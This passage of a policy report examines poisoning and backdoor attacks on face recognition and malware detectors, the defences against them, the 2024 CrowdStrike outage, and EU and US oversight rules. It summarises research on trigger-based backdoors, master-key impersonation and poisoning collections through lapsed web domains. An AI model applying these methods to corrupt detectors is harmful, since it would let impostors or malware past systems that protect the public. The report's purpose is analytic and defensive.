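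An agency that has to accept submitted pictures should set its detector according to the risk and how many staff it has. If a passport office receives 20,000 applications a day and its reviewers can examine 60 suspicious ones, it can tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.3%. For remote enrolment, Ngan and Grother favour a more sensitive setting, since the office can ask anyone flagged to come in and be photographed again.

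At automatic border gates, the morph detector adds false alarms to those from face matching, which makes queues longer. One option is to relax the face matching slightly to compensate. The gates would then catch more people with morphed passport photos but let through more impostors using borrowed passports. Another option is to skip morph detection for countries whose passport offices take the photographs themselves.

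An investigator can check a flagged photograph in several ways. Scars, moles and ear shape may differ between the photograph and the person. The image file may contain the name of the editing program, though a careful forger would remove it. Fingerprints, where the passport holds them, are much harder to fake because officials usually collect them in person.

Face recognition can also help, since a similarity score that is low for two photos of the same person but high for photos of two strangers is suspicious. But ten years of ageing or a bad selfie can produce the same score. Searching the photos of earlier applicants may be more informative, because a genuine new applicant should not closely resemble anybody on file, while a morph may match an accomplice who already has a passport.

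### Planting images in the training set

A backdoor changes the network itself, unlike morphs and poisoned templates. The attacker gets pictures containing a trigger into the training set under another person's name, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that person. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) illustrates this with an attack whose trigger is subtle make-up, which a person checking the training pictures could easily overlook. Methods that search for poisoned pictures as outliers work poorly on triggers this faint, and repairing or retraining a large network afterwards takes a lot of computation.

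A backdoor tied to one person is of limited use against a border or police system, because most of the people such a system has to recognise were not in the network's training data. The attacker needs a backdoor that also works on people enrolled later. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes one that would let an attacker pass as any enrolled person.

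The hard part of this attack is getting altered images into the training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoors that depend on such images far from feasible, because outsiders usually don't know which system they are attacking and can't change the data used to train a finished network. It also points out that earlier work, including the master key, concentrated on digital images and neglected whether a trigger still works when captured by a real camera. The paper presents its own attack, which is a reason to stress the faults of others, but both points are sound.

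They are weaker where developers collect faces from the web. Some public face collections are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. If a website's registration has lapsed, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) measured how much of three such collections had become available in this way:

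| Collection | Year | Share of data on lapsed sites | Share that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |

VGG Face lists 2.6 million pictures, so $1,000 would have bought control of about 4,400 of them. Other attacks have worked by poisoning as little as 0.01% of unchecked web data, though a face backdoor may need more. However, few people still download these collections (at least three a month for VGG Face), and a network trained before the sites lapsed is not affected. The finding shows a risk in how developers gather pictures, but it is not evidence that a government's supplier has bought a poisoned set.

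An attacker might instead work for the company that trains the network. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) raises this risk for customers who lack the computing power to train a network and outsource the training. Most government agencies are in that position, since they buy the network ready-made.

Many systems also have a second network, trained to distinguish a live person from a printed picture. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) shows that poisoned training pictures can teach this network to accept a particular fake as live. A buyer who asks only about the data used for face matching would miss this risk.

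### People who alter their own photographs

Some people poison face data to protect themselves. Companies collect photographs from social media without asking and use them to offer face searches to police forces and private customers. *Fawkes* (2020) is a free tool that makes small changes, known as cloaks, to a person's pictures before they post them. The cloaks are meant to make a network trained on these pictures learn the wrong features for that person, so that it fails to recognise an ordinary photograph taken later by a stalker or a security camera.

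Security research would call the person who uses Fawkes the attacker and the company that collects the pictures the defender. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, use these terms but note that they are odd, because the "defender" is the one invading somebody's privacy. The terms "user" and "collector" make more sense here.

Fawkes reported complete success against face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, criticised the test for using a gallery of only 50 images. It also objected that Fawkes assumed a collector trains a network on each person's pictures, whereas large systems usually just store embeddings. It found Fawkes's changes to the pictures easy to see, as had a New York Times journalist. LowKey was meant to protect people against a gallery search as well.

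Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then tested both tools on FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 people in turn, they cloaked all the pictures a collector would have found, then checked whether a system could still identify the person from an unaltered photograph. Newer networks still identified the person. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a network published in March 2021. LowKey failed against a network adapted from OpenAI's CLIP, which appeared in the same month as LowKey.

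The collector in this test didn't need to know that cloaks existed. A user computes a cloak against the networks that exist at the time and can't change it once somebody has copied the picture. The collector can keep the picture for years and run it through each new network, as every operator has to do with its stored photographs after an upgrade. A picture taken at 20 can still identify someone at 30, so the cloak has to work against every network built in the meantime.

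A collector who doesn't want to wait can train a network to resist cloaking, because the cloaking tools are public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on thousands of faces and trained a network to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions similar embeddings. The network then recognised the tools' users with high accuracy, and a separate detector identified cloaked pictures almost perfectly. Users can't check whether their cloaks work because they can't query the collector's system.

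This is a strong argument, and *Ulixes* (2020), which presents another privacy tool, accepts that it shows the need for a method that doesn't rely on poisoning. The experiment favoured the cloaks in one respect, since real people usually have some unaltered pictures online that friends or employers have posted. But its gallery held only 530 people, and a search among many millions would make more mistakes with or without cloaks. Cloaking may still protect somebody for a few months against a collector who doesn't upgrade, but it may also lead people to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can help.

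### Which of these routes reach government systems

Template poisoning is mostly a problem for phones, laptops and door entry systems. It requires a system that adds new pictures to a template based on a match alone, and no public account describes a border or police system that does this. The attacker must also return to the same camera several times under the same name. A colleague could do that at an unguarded office entrance, including a government one, but it would be much harder at a passport gate with an officer nearby.

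A backdoor would be far more serious, because one supplier's network may serve several agencies. There is little evidence that outsiders could plant one, but an agency can't rule it out by testing the network on ordinary faces, because a backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on them.

Police officers take custody photographs themselves, which leaves little opportunity for morphs or cloaks. A commercial gallery collected from the web lacks this protection, because anyone can post a stranger's face under somebody else's name. A police search of that gallery could then return the wrong name with a high match score.

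Border systems are the most exposed, because passport and visa records contain photographs that applicants supplied. CBP builds its galleries partly from those records, so one morph could let two people match the same entry every time they fly. The effect could also outlast the morph, because CBP can reuse noncitizens' arrival photographs as references. If the impostor travels first, the record may then contain a genuine photograph of the wrong person, which a morph detector would not flag.

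Europe's new system should make a shared passport harder to use, because the second person would have to match the fingerprints the first one gave. When guards suspend registration to clear a queue, they lose that protection too.

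## Defences: checking data, limiting influence and releasing updates safely

A passport office can keep most morphs out by taking the photographs itself, but a malware vendor has to accept files from strangers to find out what new malware looks like. It must therefore limit the harm those files can do at intake, during training and at release.

### Checking data as they arrive

A useful provenance record lists who submitted a file, when the vendor first saw it, who or what labelled it, and which versions of the model trained on it. The date is often more reliable than the submitter's name. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that one attacker can pose as many users but usually can't backdate a sample if the collector records when it arrived. The creation date stored inside a program is less reliable because its developer can set it to anything.

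A vendor can also cap how many files it accepts from any one source. Suppose it trains on a million files and accepts at most 100 from each source. Lan and colleagues made detectors block one chosen app using altered copies that made up 0.015% of the training data. That would be 150 files here, so an attacker would need only two accounts to get around the cap. Caps work better when accounts are hard to get, as with paying customers or partner companies. The vendor can also limit the total number of near-identical files it accepts across all sources. Opening more accounts doesn't get around this limit, but the limit also excludes some legitimate software that comes in many similar versions.

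Labels need independent confirmation, and two antivirus verdicts don't provide it if one company copied the other. A sandbox report or an analyst's examination is better evidence. Analysts can't examine every file, but they can concentrate on labels that would do the most harm if false, such as a "malicious" label on a file that resembles a popular banking app. At ten minutes each, 150 such files would take 25 hours, and an analyst would probably notice a pattern of false labels much sooner. These checks don't stop a backdoor planted with correctly labelled files.

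### Removing suspicious data before training

Outlier removal discards examples that lie far from the rest, so it works best against conspicuous poison, as Severi and colleagues found.

The vendor can instead measure how new data affect the model. It keeps a trusted set of files with carefully checked labels, trains one model with a new batch and one without, and compares their errors on the trusted set. For example, if the model trained without the batch makes 30 errors on 1,000 trusted files and the vendor allows at most three more, it rejects the batch if the model trained with it makes 34 or more.

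| New batch | Errors with the batch | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new files | 28 | Keep |
| Malware labelled as harmless | 47 | Reject |
| A new kind of installer that resembles some old malware | 35 | Reject, wrongly |
| Harmless programs that carry a backdoor trigger | 30 | Keep, wrongly |

The backdoor passes because no trusted file contains the trigger. A targeted attack can also pass if the trusted set doesn't include the target. Small changes are also hard to detect. The false-label attack in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* lowered average F1 by at most 0.15 percentage points, roughly the effect of one or two extra errors in 1,000 files.

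Training a model for every batch takes a lot of computation. Collinge and colleagues tested a rule for online learning that needs less. The learner skips a new example if its current model gives the example's label a probability below 10%. Their attacker supplied about a tenth of the data and tried to make a model confuse handwritten sixes and nines. Without the rule, the error rate between those two digits rose from 12% to 25%. The rule prevented the rise and did no harm when there was no attack.

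In malware detection, however, this rule would discard some of the most valuable labels. Suppose a detector gives a new tax program a 95% chance of being malicious, and an analyst finds it harmless. The model gave "harmless" only 5%, so the rule rejects the analyst's correction. Collinge and colleagues warn that a strict limit makes the learner slower to adapt. A vendor could exempt its own analysts' labels if it has recorded which ones they are.

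### Limiting what each example can do

Training usually averages the changes that a group of examples would make to each weight. If nine files would each raise a weight by 0.1 and one poisoned file would lower it by 5, the average is −0.41, so a single file reverses the result. Robust averaging reduces that file's influence. One method uses the median of the ten changes, which is +0.1. Another clips each change to between −0.2 and +0.2 before averaging, which gives +0.07.

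Both methods also limit the influence of honest samples that differ from the majority. If nine ordinary files would leave a weight unchanged and the only sample of a new malware family would raise it by 5, the median change is zero and the model learns nothing from the new sample. With clipping, the weight rises by only 0.02.

An ensemble trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their votes. If a fixed rule assigns each file to exactly one of 100 models, a poisoned file can corrupt only one vote. Suppose 80 models call a program malicious and 20 call it harmless. An attacker would have to reverse 30 votes to produce even a tie, so 29 poisoned files can't change the verdict, whatever they contain. But each model learns from only 1% of the data, and an attack on a large vendor's detector could use thousands of files.

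Wang and Feizi divide the data by date instead, so the protection doesn't depend on how many files are poisoned. In one version, the vendor trains a new model each month on that month's data alone, and the latest 24 models vote. An attacker who started seven months ago can have corrupted at most seven of them. If 20 models call a file malicious and the four that disagree are all older than those seven, the attacker can at best reduce the vote to 13 against 11. The computation is modest because the vendor trains only one model a month and reuses the others.

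Wang and Feizi tested this on about 192,000 news headlines, which a model had to sort into 41 categories. For a sizable share of the headlines, they proved that no attack begun within the previous eight to eleven months would change the answer. Voting was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, though that model was right only 54% of the time.

The vote would probably do more harm in malware detection. If a new family appeared that older models didn't recognise, the vote would let it through until 13 monthly models had learned to detect it, which would take more than a year. Old data can be a poor fit for a fast-moving subject. For the world news headlines, a model trained on the latest month was right 59% of the time, while one trained on the latest twelve months was right only 26% of the time.

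### Why new software can look like poison

A poisoned file and a file from a genuinely new program can both look unlike anything in the training data, and a filter cannot directly detect intent. Suppose 100,000 new files arrive in a day, of which 1,000 are unusual but genuine and 30 are poisoned. A filter that removes 90% of the poisoned files, 20% of the unusual ones and 0.1% of the rest would discard 27 poisoned files and about 299 genuine ones. The vendor would lose a fifth of the files that could teach its model the most. In practice the loss could be greater, since the three-model filter that Dolejš and colleagues tested rejected 15.5% of all clean files.

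Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, looked for a way to distinguish backdoored samples from genuinely new ones. They replaced some of a sample's most important features with values from other samples and measured how much the model's malware score changed. The score should change sharply for a backdoored sample once the replacements damage its trigger, and less for a new sample, whose score doesn't depend on a trigger.

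They trained models on network traffic with a backdoor in 5% of the harmless samples, leaving out one application each time to stand for new traffic. With Gmail left out, the scores changed on average by about:

- 225% for poisoned samples
- 150% for Gmail
- 25% to 75% for familiar traffic

DUBIOUS, an older poison detector, caught 96% of poisoned samples in its main test but misclassified 32% of all samples, mostly by flagging harmless traffic. It misclassified 72% of the unfamiliar Gmail traffic. In a test on Android apps, poisoned samples also changed most, followed by apps from unfamiliar malware families.

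The new method seems promising, but Yudin and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the averages don't show how much the groups overlap. Their best cut-off for the network traffic was between 140% and 160%, close to the average for Gmail, so a vendor might still reject a lot of genuinely new data. The test also needs a model that has already learned the backdoor, so it can help catch malware that carries the trigger, or further poison before the next retraining, but it can't be expected to recognise the first poisoned files to arrive.

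### Proving a limit on the damage

Filters are known to work only against the attacks they have been tested on. A certified defence comes with a proof that limits how much harm any attack up to a stated size can do. The two voting schemes are examples, but they require the vendor to change how it builds its detector.

Other methods certify ordinary training by tracking the range of values that each weight could take under any permitted attack. Suppose a weight ends at 0.5 in clean training, each example's contribution lies between −1 and 1, and each update moves the weight by a tenth of the average over 100 examples. An attacker who replaces one example per update can shift the weight by at most 0.002 each time. After 250 updates the weight could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and after 1,000 anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5, so the method can no longer prove whether the corresponding feature counts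 for or against a file. The range widens further in real training, because a shifted weight changes what the clean examples contribute.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) provides a framework for certifying training in roughly this way, and suggests combining it with voting schemes. Such methods can handle large models, but the limit they prove may allow for much more damage than an attacker could cause. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, calculate the exact limit by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. The solution to this problem is the most damaging attack possible.

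The method takes a lot of computing time and has so far produced exact results only for small, linear models. The guarantee also holds only for one random starting point and one fixed order of training data, and it assumes that each poisoned example replaces a clean one. In malware detection, attackers add files to a vendor's feed rather than replacing clean ones, and the vendor can't know the order in advance. Sosnin and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that can be used to find where faster methods are too pessimistic.

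### Attackers who watch the model and adapt

Most certificates assume that the attacker chooses all the poison before training begins. But someone attacking a system that learns online can watch the effect of each item before choosing the next. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) offer what they believe is the first general method for certifying a limit on such an attacker's effect. They assume that each new item has a fixed chance of being hostile, say 5%, and that the attacker sees the model's whole history and can submit anything within an allowed region, such as the range of items that an outlier filter would accept.

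The certificate limits the model's average loss, a measure of its error, over the long run. To prove it, the defender assigns a score to every possible state of the model and looks at this quantity:

loss now + expected score after the next update − score now

Suppose the loss from an update plus the change in the model's score can never exceed some number *C*, whatever the state of the model and whatever the attacker sends. Over many updates, the scores cancel in the total except for the first and last, whose effect on the average shrinks as updates accumulate, so the long-run average loss can't exceed *C*. The defender looks for the scores that make *C* as small as possible.

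An example with a learner that estimates an average shows how tight the result can be. Let the true average be 0, the current estimate θ and the loss θ². Each update moves the estimate a small fraction η of the way towards the new item. The attacker supplies 5% of the items, and each hostile value *z* must lie between −1 and 1. If the score is θ²/η and η is very small, the quantity above is almost exactly:

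2 × 0.05 × θ*z* − θ²

Its largest value is 0.0025, when *z* = 1 and θ = 0.05. An attacker who always sends 1 pushes the estimate to about 0.05, so the limit is exact in this case.

For classifiers, the certified limits on damage are less close to the damage that attacks did in tests. Bose and colleagues could compute certificates only for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and they had to replace some of the problem's conditions with simpler, less strict ones. They tested pairs of image classes from three collections, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. All three kinds of attack did less damage than the certificates allowed. They plot the gap but don't give its size, and it could reflect weak attacks as well as loose limits.

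The certificates also help in choosing settings that balance ordinary accuracy against the worst case. One setting controls how much the classifier shrinks its weights at each update, which makes the influence of old examples fade. The update rule implies that the direct influence of one example halves after about 2,300 updates at the strongest settings tested and about 4.6 million at the weakest. Faster fading removes old poison sooner, but also what the model learned from old malware.

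The guarantee is weaker for a malware vendor because the proof assumes that genuine data come from a source that doesn't change. It therefore leaves out concept drift, the reason for learning online. The guarantee also limits only the long-run average harm, which allows short periods of much greater harm. An attacker who needs one bad model on release day could still succeed. Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work.

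### Testing a new version before release

Since some poisoned data will get through, the vendor should run a regression test on each new version before releasing it, using a fixed collection of malware that the old version caught and legitimate software that must keep working. This can reveal security regressions like those Ghiani and colleagues measured. The collection and its labels must not come from the same feed as the training data. An agency that replaces its face recognition network needs an equivalent set of photographs from its own cameras, partly to check the new threshold.

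The vendor can then run the new model silently beside the old one. Both score the same live files, but only the old model's verdicts take effect. If a large customer sees a million files in a day and the models disagree about 0.1% of them, analysts have 1,000 disagreements to sample from that day. They may find that the new model would block a payroll program that nobody had thought to include in the regression test. They would not find a backdoor unless somebody had already used the trigger. Silent running also keeps customers on the older model for additional days.

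A staged release sends the new version to a few machines, waits, and then moves on to larger groups. Suppose the update goes to 8,500 machines first and wrongly blocks a program that one machine in 10,000 has installed. There is about a 43% chance that none of the first group has the program. A second group of 85,000 would almost certainly include some machines that do. Staged release can catch crashes and false alarms because users notice them. Users don't complain about malware that the new version misses, so a first day without complaints is little evidence that detection still works.

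If an update goes wrong, the vendor can roll back to the previous version. That version was trained on fewer recent malware samples, and it may also be corrupted if the poisoned data entered the training set months ago. To make rollback possible for facial recognition, the operator also has to keep the old templates and threshold.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty content update to Falcon, an EDR product from the American company CrowdStrike, crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the content as behavioural rules, "separate and distinct" from the product's AI. The incident involved no poisoned data and no model that had learned something wrong, but it is still the best evidence of what a bad update to security software can do. A faulty model could reach customers in a similar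 way.

The failure took several steps:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to Falcon. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in that field.
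4. The software that checked the rules expected 21 inputs and approved them.
5. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The harm was disproportionate because many of those machines ran essential services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off the air and customers cut off from banking and healthcare, and TechTarget reported disruption at government agencies. Ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

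CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule by hand, under heavy load and with 12 automated cases, but the automated cases all had the same gap. Silent running would probably not have helped either, because the crash happened when the program evaluated the rule, before any verdict could take effect. A staged release would have limited the damage, since the first machines would have crashed soon after they received the file. CrowdStrike itself concluded that every such update should go out in stages.

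By early August 2024 CrowdStrike had corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every field with specific values, and it tests every new set of rules before release. It sends updates to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, waiting at each stage and rolling the update back if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install updates. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review its code and its quality checks.

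Microsoft responded by calling on the whole industry to prioritise safe deployment and disaster recovery. Moving security software out of the kernel would make such a crash less harmful, but in August 2024 CrowdStrike said Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could work without a kernel component.

When customers control the timing of updates, a government agency has to decide how long to wait. Waiting three days before installing new rules lets other customers discover the faults, but it leaves the agency without protection against whatever the rules detect during that time. The agency could install updates at once on ordinary office computers and wait a few hours on the machines that run emergency services.

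### What each defence stops and costs

| Defence | What it can stop | Cost in delay or adaptation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and source limits | Floods of files from one source | Little delay; excludes some honest bulk contributors | Mostly reasoning; false accounts weaken it |
| Independent label checks | Malware labelled harmless, and the reverse | Minutes to weeks per file | Laboratory attacks that did no noticeable harm with correct labels |
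| Outlier removal | Conspicuous poison | Loses unusual genuine files | Tests on malware, with mixed results |
| Trusted-set test | Poison that lowers general accuracy | Extra training for each batch | Only a cheaper variant tested here, on handwritten digits |
| Voting among monthly models | Any attack that started recently | May ignore new malware for a year | Proof, and a test on news headlines |
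| Certificates for adaptive attacks | Long-run harm to simple models | Settings that slow learning | Proof, and tests on images and text ratings |
| Regression tests | Known threats let back in, known software blocked | Hours, once the collection exists | Measured regressions in Android detectors |
| Silent running | False alarms on live files | Days | Mostly reasoning |
| Staged release and rollback | Crashes and sudden false alarms | Hours to days | The 2024 outage |

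The release checks are the easiest defence to justify because they also protect against honest mistakes, which are more common than proven attacks. They are least effective against a stealthy backdoor. To stop one, a vendor relies on limiting near-identical files, looking for triggers and knowing where its data comes from, and none of these is guaranteed to work at the scale of a commercial product.

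### Removing poison after the fact

Deleting a poisoned file from the training set doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Suppose a vendor discovers in June that one contributor has been submitting poisoned files since January. If each month's training starts from the previous model, the poisoned files have affected every version since January. The vendor has to return to the December version and repeat six months of updates without the contributor's files. It can do so only if it kept the December version and recorded which files went into each update.

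Recovering from poisoning is easier with Wang and Feizi's monthly models when each one trains on a single month, because the vendor can drop the affected models and let the others vote while it trains replacements. Wang and Feizi also suggest that if defenders could find and reverse poisoning soon after an attack succeeds, attackers would gain little from each long campaign.

The labels are harder to repair. A poisoned model that labels its own training data may have mislabelled thousands of files from honest sources, and a search for the attacker's submissions wouldn't find them. Other antivirus companies may also have copied the wrong verdicts, and the vendor can't retrain their products.

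In a facial recognition system, deleting a morph may leave the impostor's arrival photographs in the passport holder's record. Investigators have to trace every photograph added after a match with the morph, every template made from those photographs and every copy sent to another agency. They then need fingerprints or other independent evidence to decide which of the two people each photograph shows.

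## Oversight of systems that change after approval

A government usually approves a malware detector or a facial recognition system based on a test of one version. Soon afterward, the supplier may replace the model, or the agency may add a million faces or lower the threshold. European law partly provides for such changes, and American rules require agencies to watch for them. But neither set of rules clearly covers malware detectors, which change the most.

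### What a face recognition test covers

NIST's evaluations are the best public evidence of how well face recognition algorithms work, and the FBI requires its suppliers to have published results from them. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developers have not seen. The published error rates apply only to the submitted version. Taking part is voluntary, and a good result does not authorise a system's use.

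An agency then uses the software with its own cameras, gallery and threshold. If the gallery triples and the threshold stays the same, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery becomes up to three times as likely to return a wrong match. The NIST result, though still correct, no longer describes the results officers get.

A new version of the software needs a new test too, because error rates can change as much as IDEMIA says its own did between 2025 and 2026. NIST's tests also cannot be expected to reveal a backdoor.

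### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with change after approval more directly than any American or British rule. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, Article 15 of the Act requires its provider to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The rule on feedback loops may not cover a face record in which one wrong match leads to more, because a supplier could argue that a fixed network with a growing gallery does not "continue to learn".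 The Act's general requirements on accuracy and robustness would still apply.

The Act also defines when a changed system needs a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The table applies these rules to some likely changes.

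| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The police enrol more people | No new assessment, because this is normal use |
| The police connect a search system for old photographs to live cameras | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
| The supplier installs a new neural network | New assessment if it affects compliance and the supplier did not plan for it |
| The supplier retrains the model within documented limits | No new assessment |
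| Retraining pushes error rates past those limits | New assessment if the system may no longer comply |

A backdoor could go unnoticed under the exception, because a poisoned retraining run could look exactly like the change the provider had planned. The safety of the exception therefore depends on how well the provider checks its training data.

After a system is approved, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. Remote biometric identification systems must log which reference database each search used, which would help an investigator work out later what a changing database contained at the time.

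### Which systems the Act leaves out

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. One is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. A police search of a face database usually falls into this category. The category excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so it does not cover most passport gates. A separate category covers systems that border authorities use to recognise or identify people, but it excludes the verification of travel documents. The Act also bans live face recognition by police in public places, except for a few listed purposes such as searching for a missing person.

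Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force and a security service share a system, the Act should still cover the police's use, because the system is not exclusively for those purposes.

Annex III does not list malware detection. The nearest category is safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as such. Recital 54 makes a similar exception for biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity or personal data protection, which could cover a face login on an office computer. Most malware detectors therefore fall outside the Act's rule on data poisoning, even though they learn from strangers' files more than most other systems do.

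The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, adds a paragraph to Article 6 under which an AI system qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A detector at a water plant could do that by wrongly isolating a control computer. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a court might decide that such a detector is high-risk. That argument would be much harder to make for a detector on an ordinary office network.

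Malware detectors do come under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which lists software that finds and removes malware among its "important" products. Its main duties, due to apply from December 2027, cover secure design and handling vulnerabilities but do not specifically address poisoned training data.

### Later deadlines, and a reason not to upgrade

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start of the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including police and border systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so suppliers of police face recognition don't have to comply with Article 15 until then. The rules for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws now start on 2 August 2028. The European Union blamed the postponement on late technical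 standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The Omnibus also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring after sale with guidance and a voluntary template. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish both, only three months before suppliers of police and border systems have to comply.

If a supplier lawfully sold or installed at least one unit of a system before the European Union's rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those rules. Once the design changes significantly, the full set of duties applies. The European Union does not explain whether monthly retraining counts as such a change.

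This gives suppliers a reason to leave old software unchanged, although British police forces with the ageing Cognitec algorithm needed theirs changed. The 2024 Act limited the problem by requiring high-risk systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030, even if nothing in them changes. It gave the EU's large border databases, including the Entry/Exit System, until the end of 2030.

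### What American agencies have to check

In the United States, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It binds federal agencies but not their suppliers. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person reviews the output.

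The White House presumes that some uses are high-impact, including biometric identification in law enforcement, one-to-many identification in public spaces and control of access to government buildings. An agency that disagrees has to explain why in writing.

Malware detection is not on that list. It could still meet the definition, which includes significant effects on critical infrastructure and on information the government marks as sensitive. But the memorandum does not apply to national security systems, and its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. An agency could argue that its EDR product is covered or that it is not.

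For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices. Four of them matter most for systems that change:

| Practice | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | An agency without access to the model must test it another way, for example by sending it queries or giving the vendor test data |
| Impact assessment | The agency describes the data behind the system, has somebody outside the development team review the assessment, and schedules reassessments after significant modifications |
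| Ongoing monitoring | The agency looks for changes in the system, its data and the way people use it |
| Appeals | People affected by a decision can get a timely human review |

The other three are staff training, human oversight and a way for users and the public to give feedback.

The definition of a significant modification is usefully broader than the EU's because it includes changes in the conditions of use that make earlier tests misleading. A gallery that grew tenfold could therefore require a reassessment even if the software stayed the same.

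A vendor that receives the agency's test data and reports its own results could tune its product to pass. The Executive Office of the President encourages agencies to check that vendors don't rely on the test data in training, and to document where the training data came from. It also advises that contracts bar vendors from using agency data to improve their commercial products without express permission. Such a term would help settle whether EDR vendors train on agencies' files, but it is only advice, and an agency could grant permission in the contract itself.

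An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm every year that it still needs the waiver. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and so are small, short pilots that the chief AI officer approves. All other high-impact uses had to comply by 3 April 2026 or stop.

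### What Homeland Security's inventory shows

Agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses. In the list it posted in January 2026, DHS classified 51 uses as high-impact and decided that another 46 it had presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS therefore excused almost half of these 97 uses from the minimum practices, usually on the grounds that the AI supported a decision but was not the principal basis for it. MeriTalk reported that 30 of the uses on the list involved facial recognition.

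ICE's face-scanning app, Mobile Fortify, was on the list as high-impact and had the security authorization that government computer systems need. But DHS marked all the AI safeguards as "in progress", including testing before deployment, independent review, the impact assessment and the appeal process. DHS had not yet listed any potential harms because it planned to identify them during the impact assessment.

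This did not break the memorandum's deadline, which was still two months away, but it shows how little protection the rules gave in the meantime. ICE had not finished its "pre-deployment" testing eight months after deployment. ICE's explanation that CBP owns the models doesn't fully explain the delay, because M-25-21 includes instructions for testing models that agencies can't inspect.

DHS missed the deadline and didn't update the list until July. By then it had generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The article doesn't discuss Mobile Fortify, so it doesn't show whether ICE now has an appeal process.

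DHS also changed how it classified some uses. A visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud no longer counts as high-impact because, DHS explained, the tool only helps staff search for information. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to "pilot", although it had listed the reader as operational since September 2025, and deleted its answers about safeguards, which had all read "in progress". Pilots are exempt from most of the requirements, so the new label reduced ICE's duties whether or not the tool had changed.

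DHS moved one use the other way, raising a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but declared an appeal process "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told FedScoop that the tool could lead to somebody being detained or stopped from travelling. He argued that DHS should give a written reason for every downgrade. That would be a modest requirement, because an agency that has properly decided on a downgrade should already have one.

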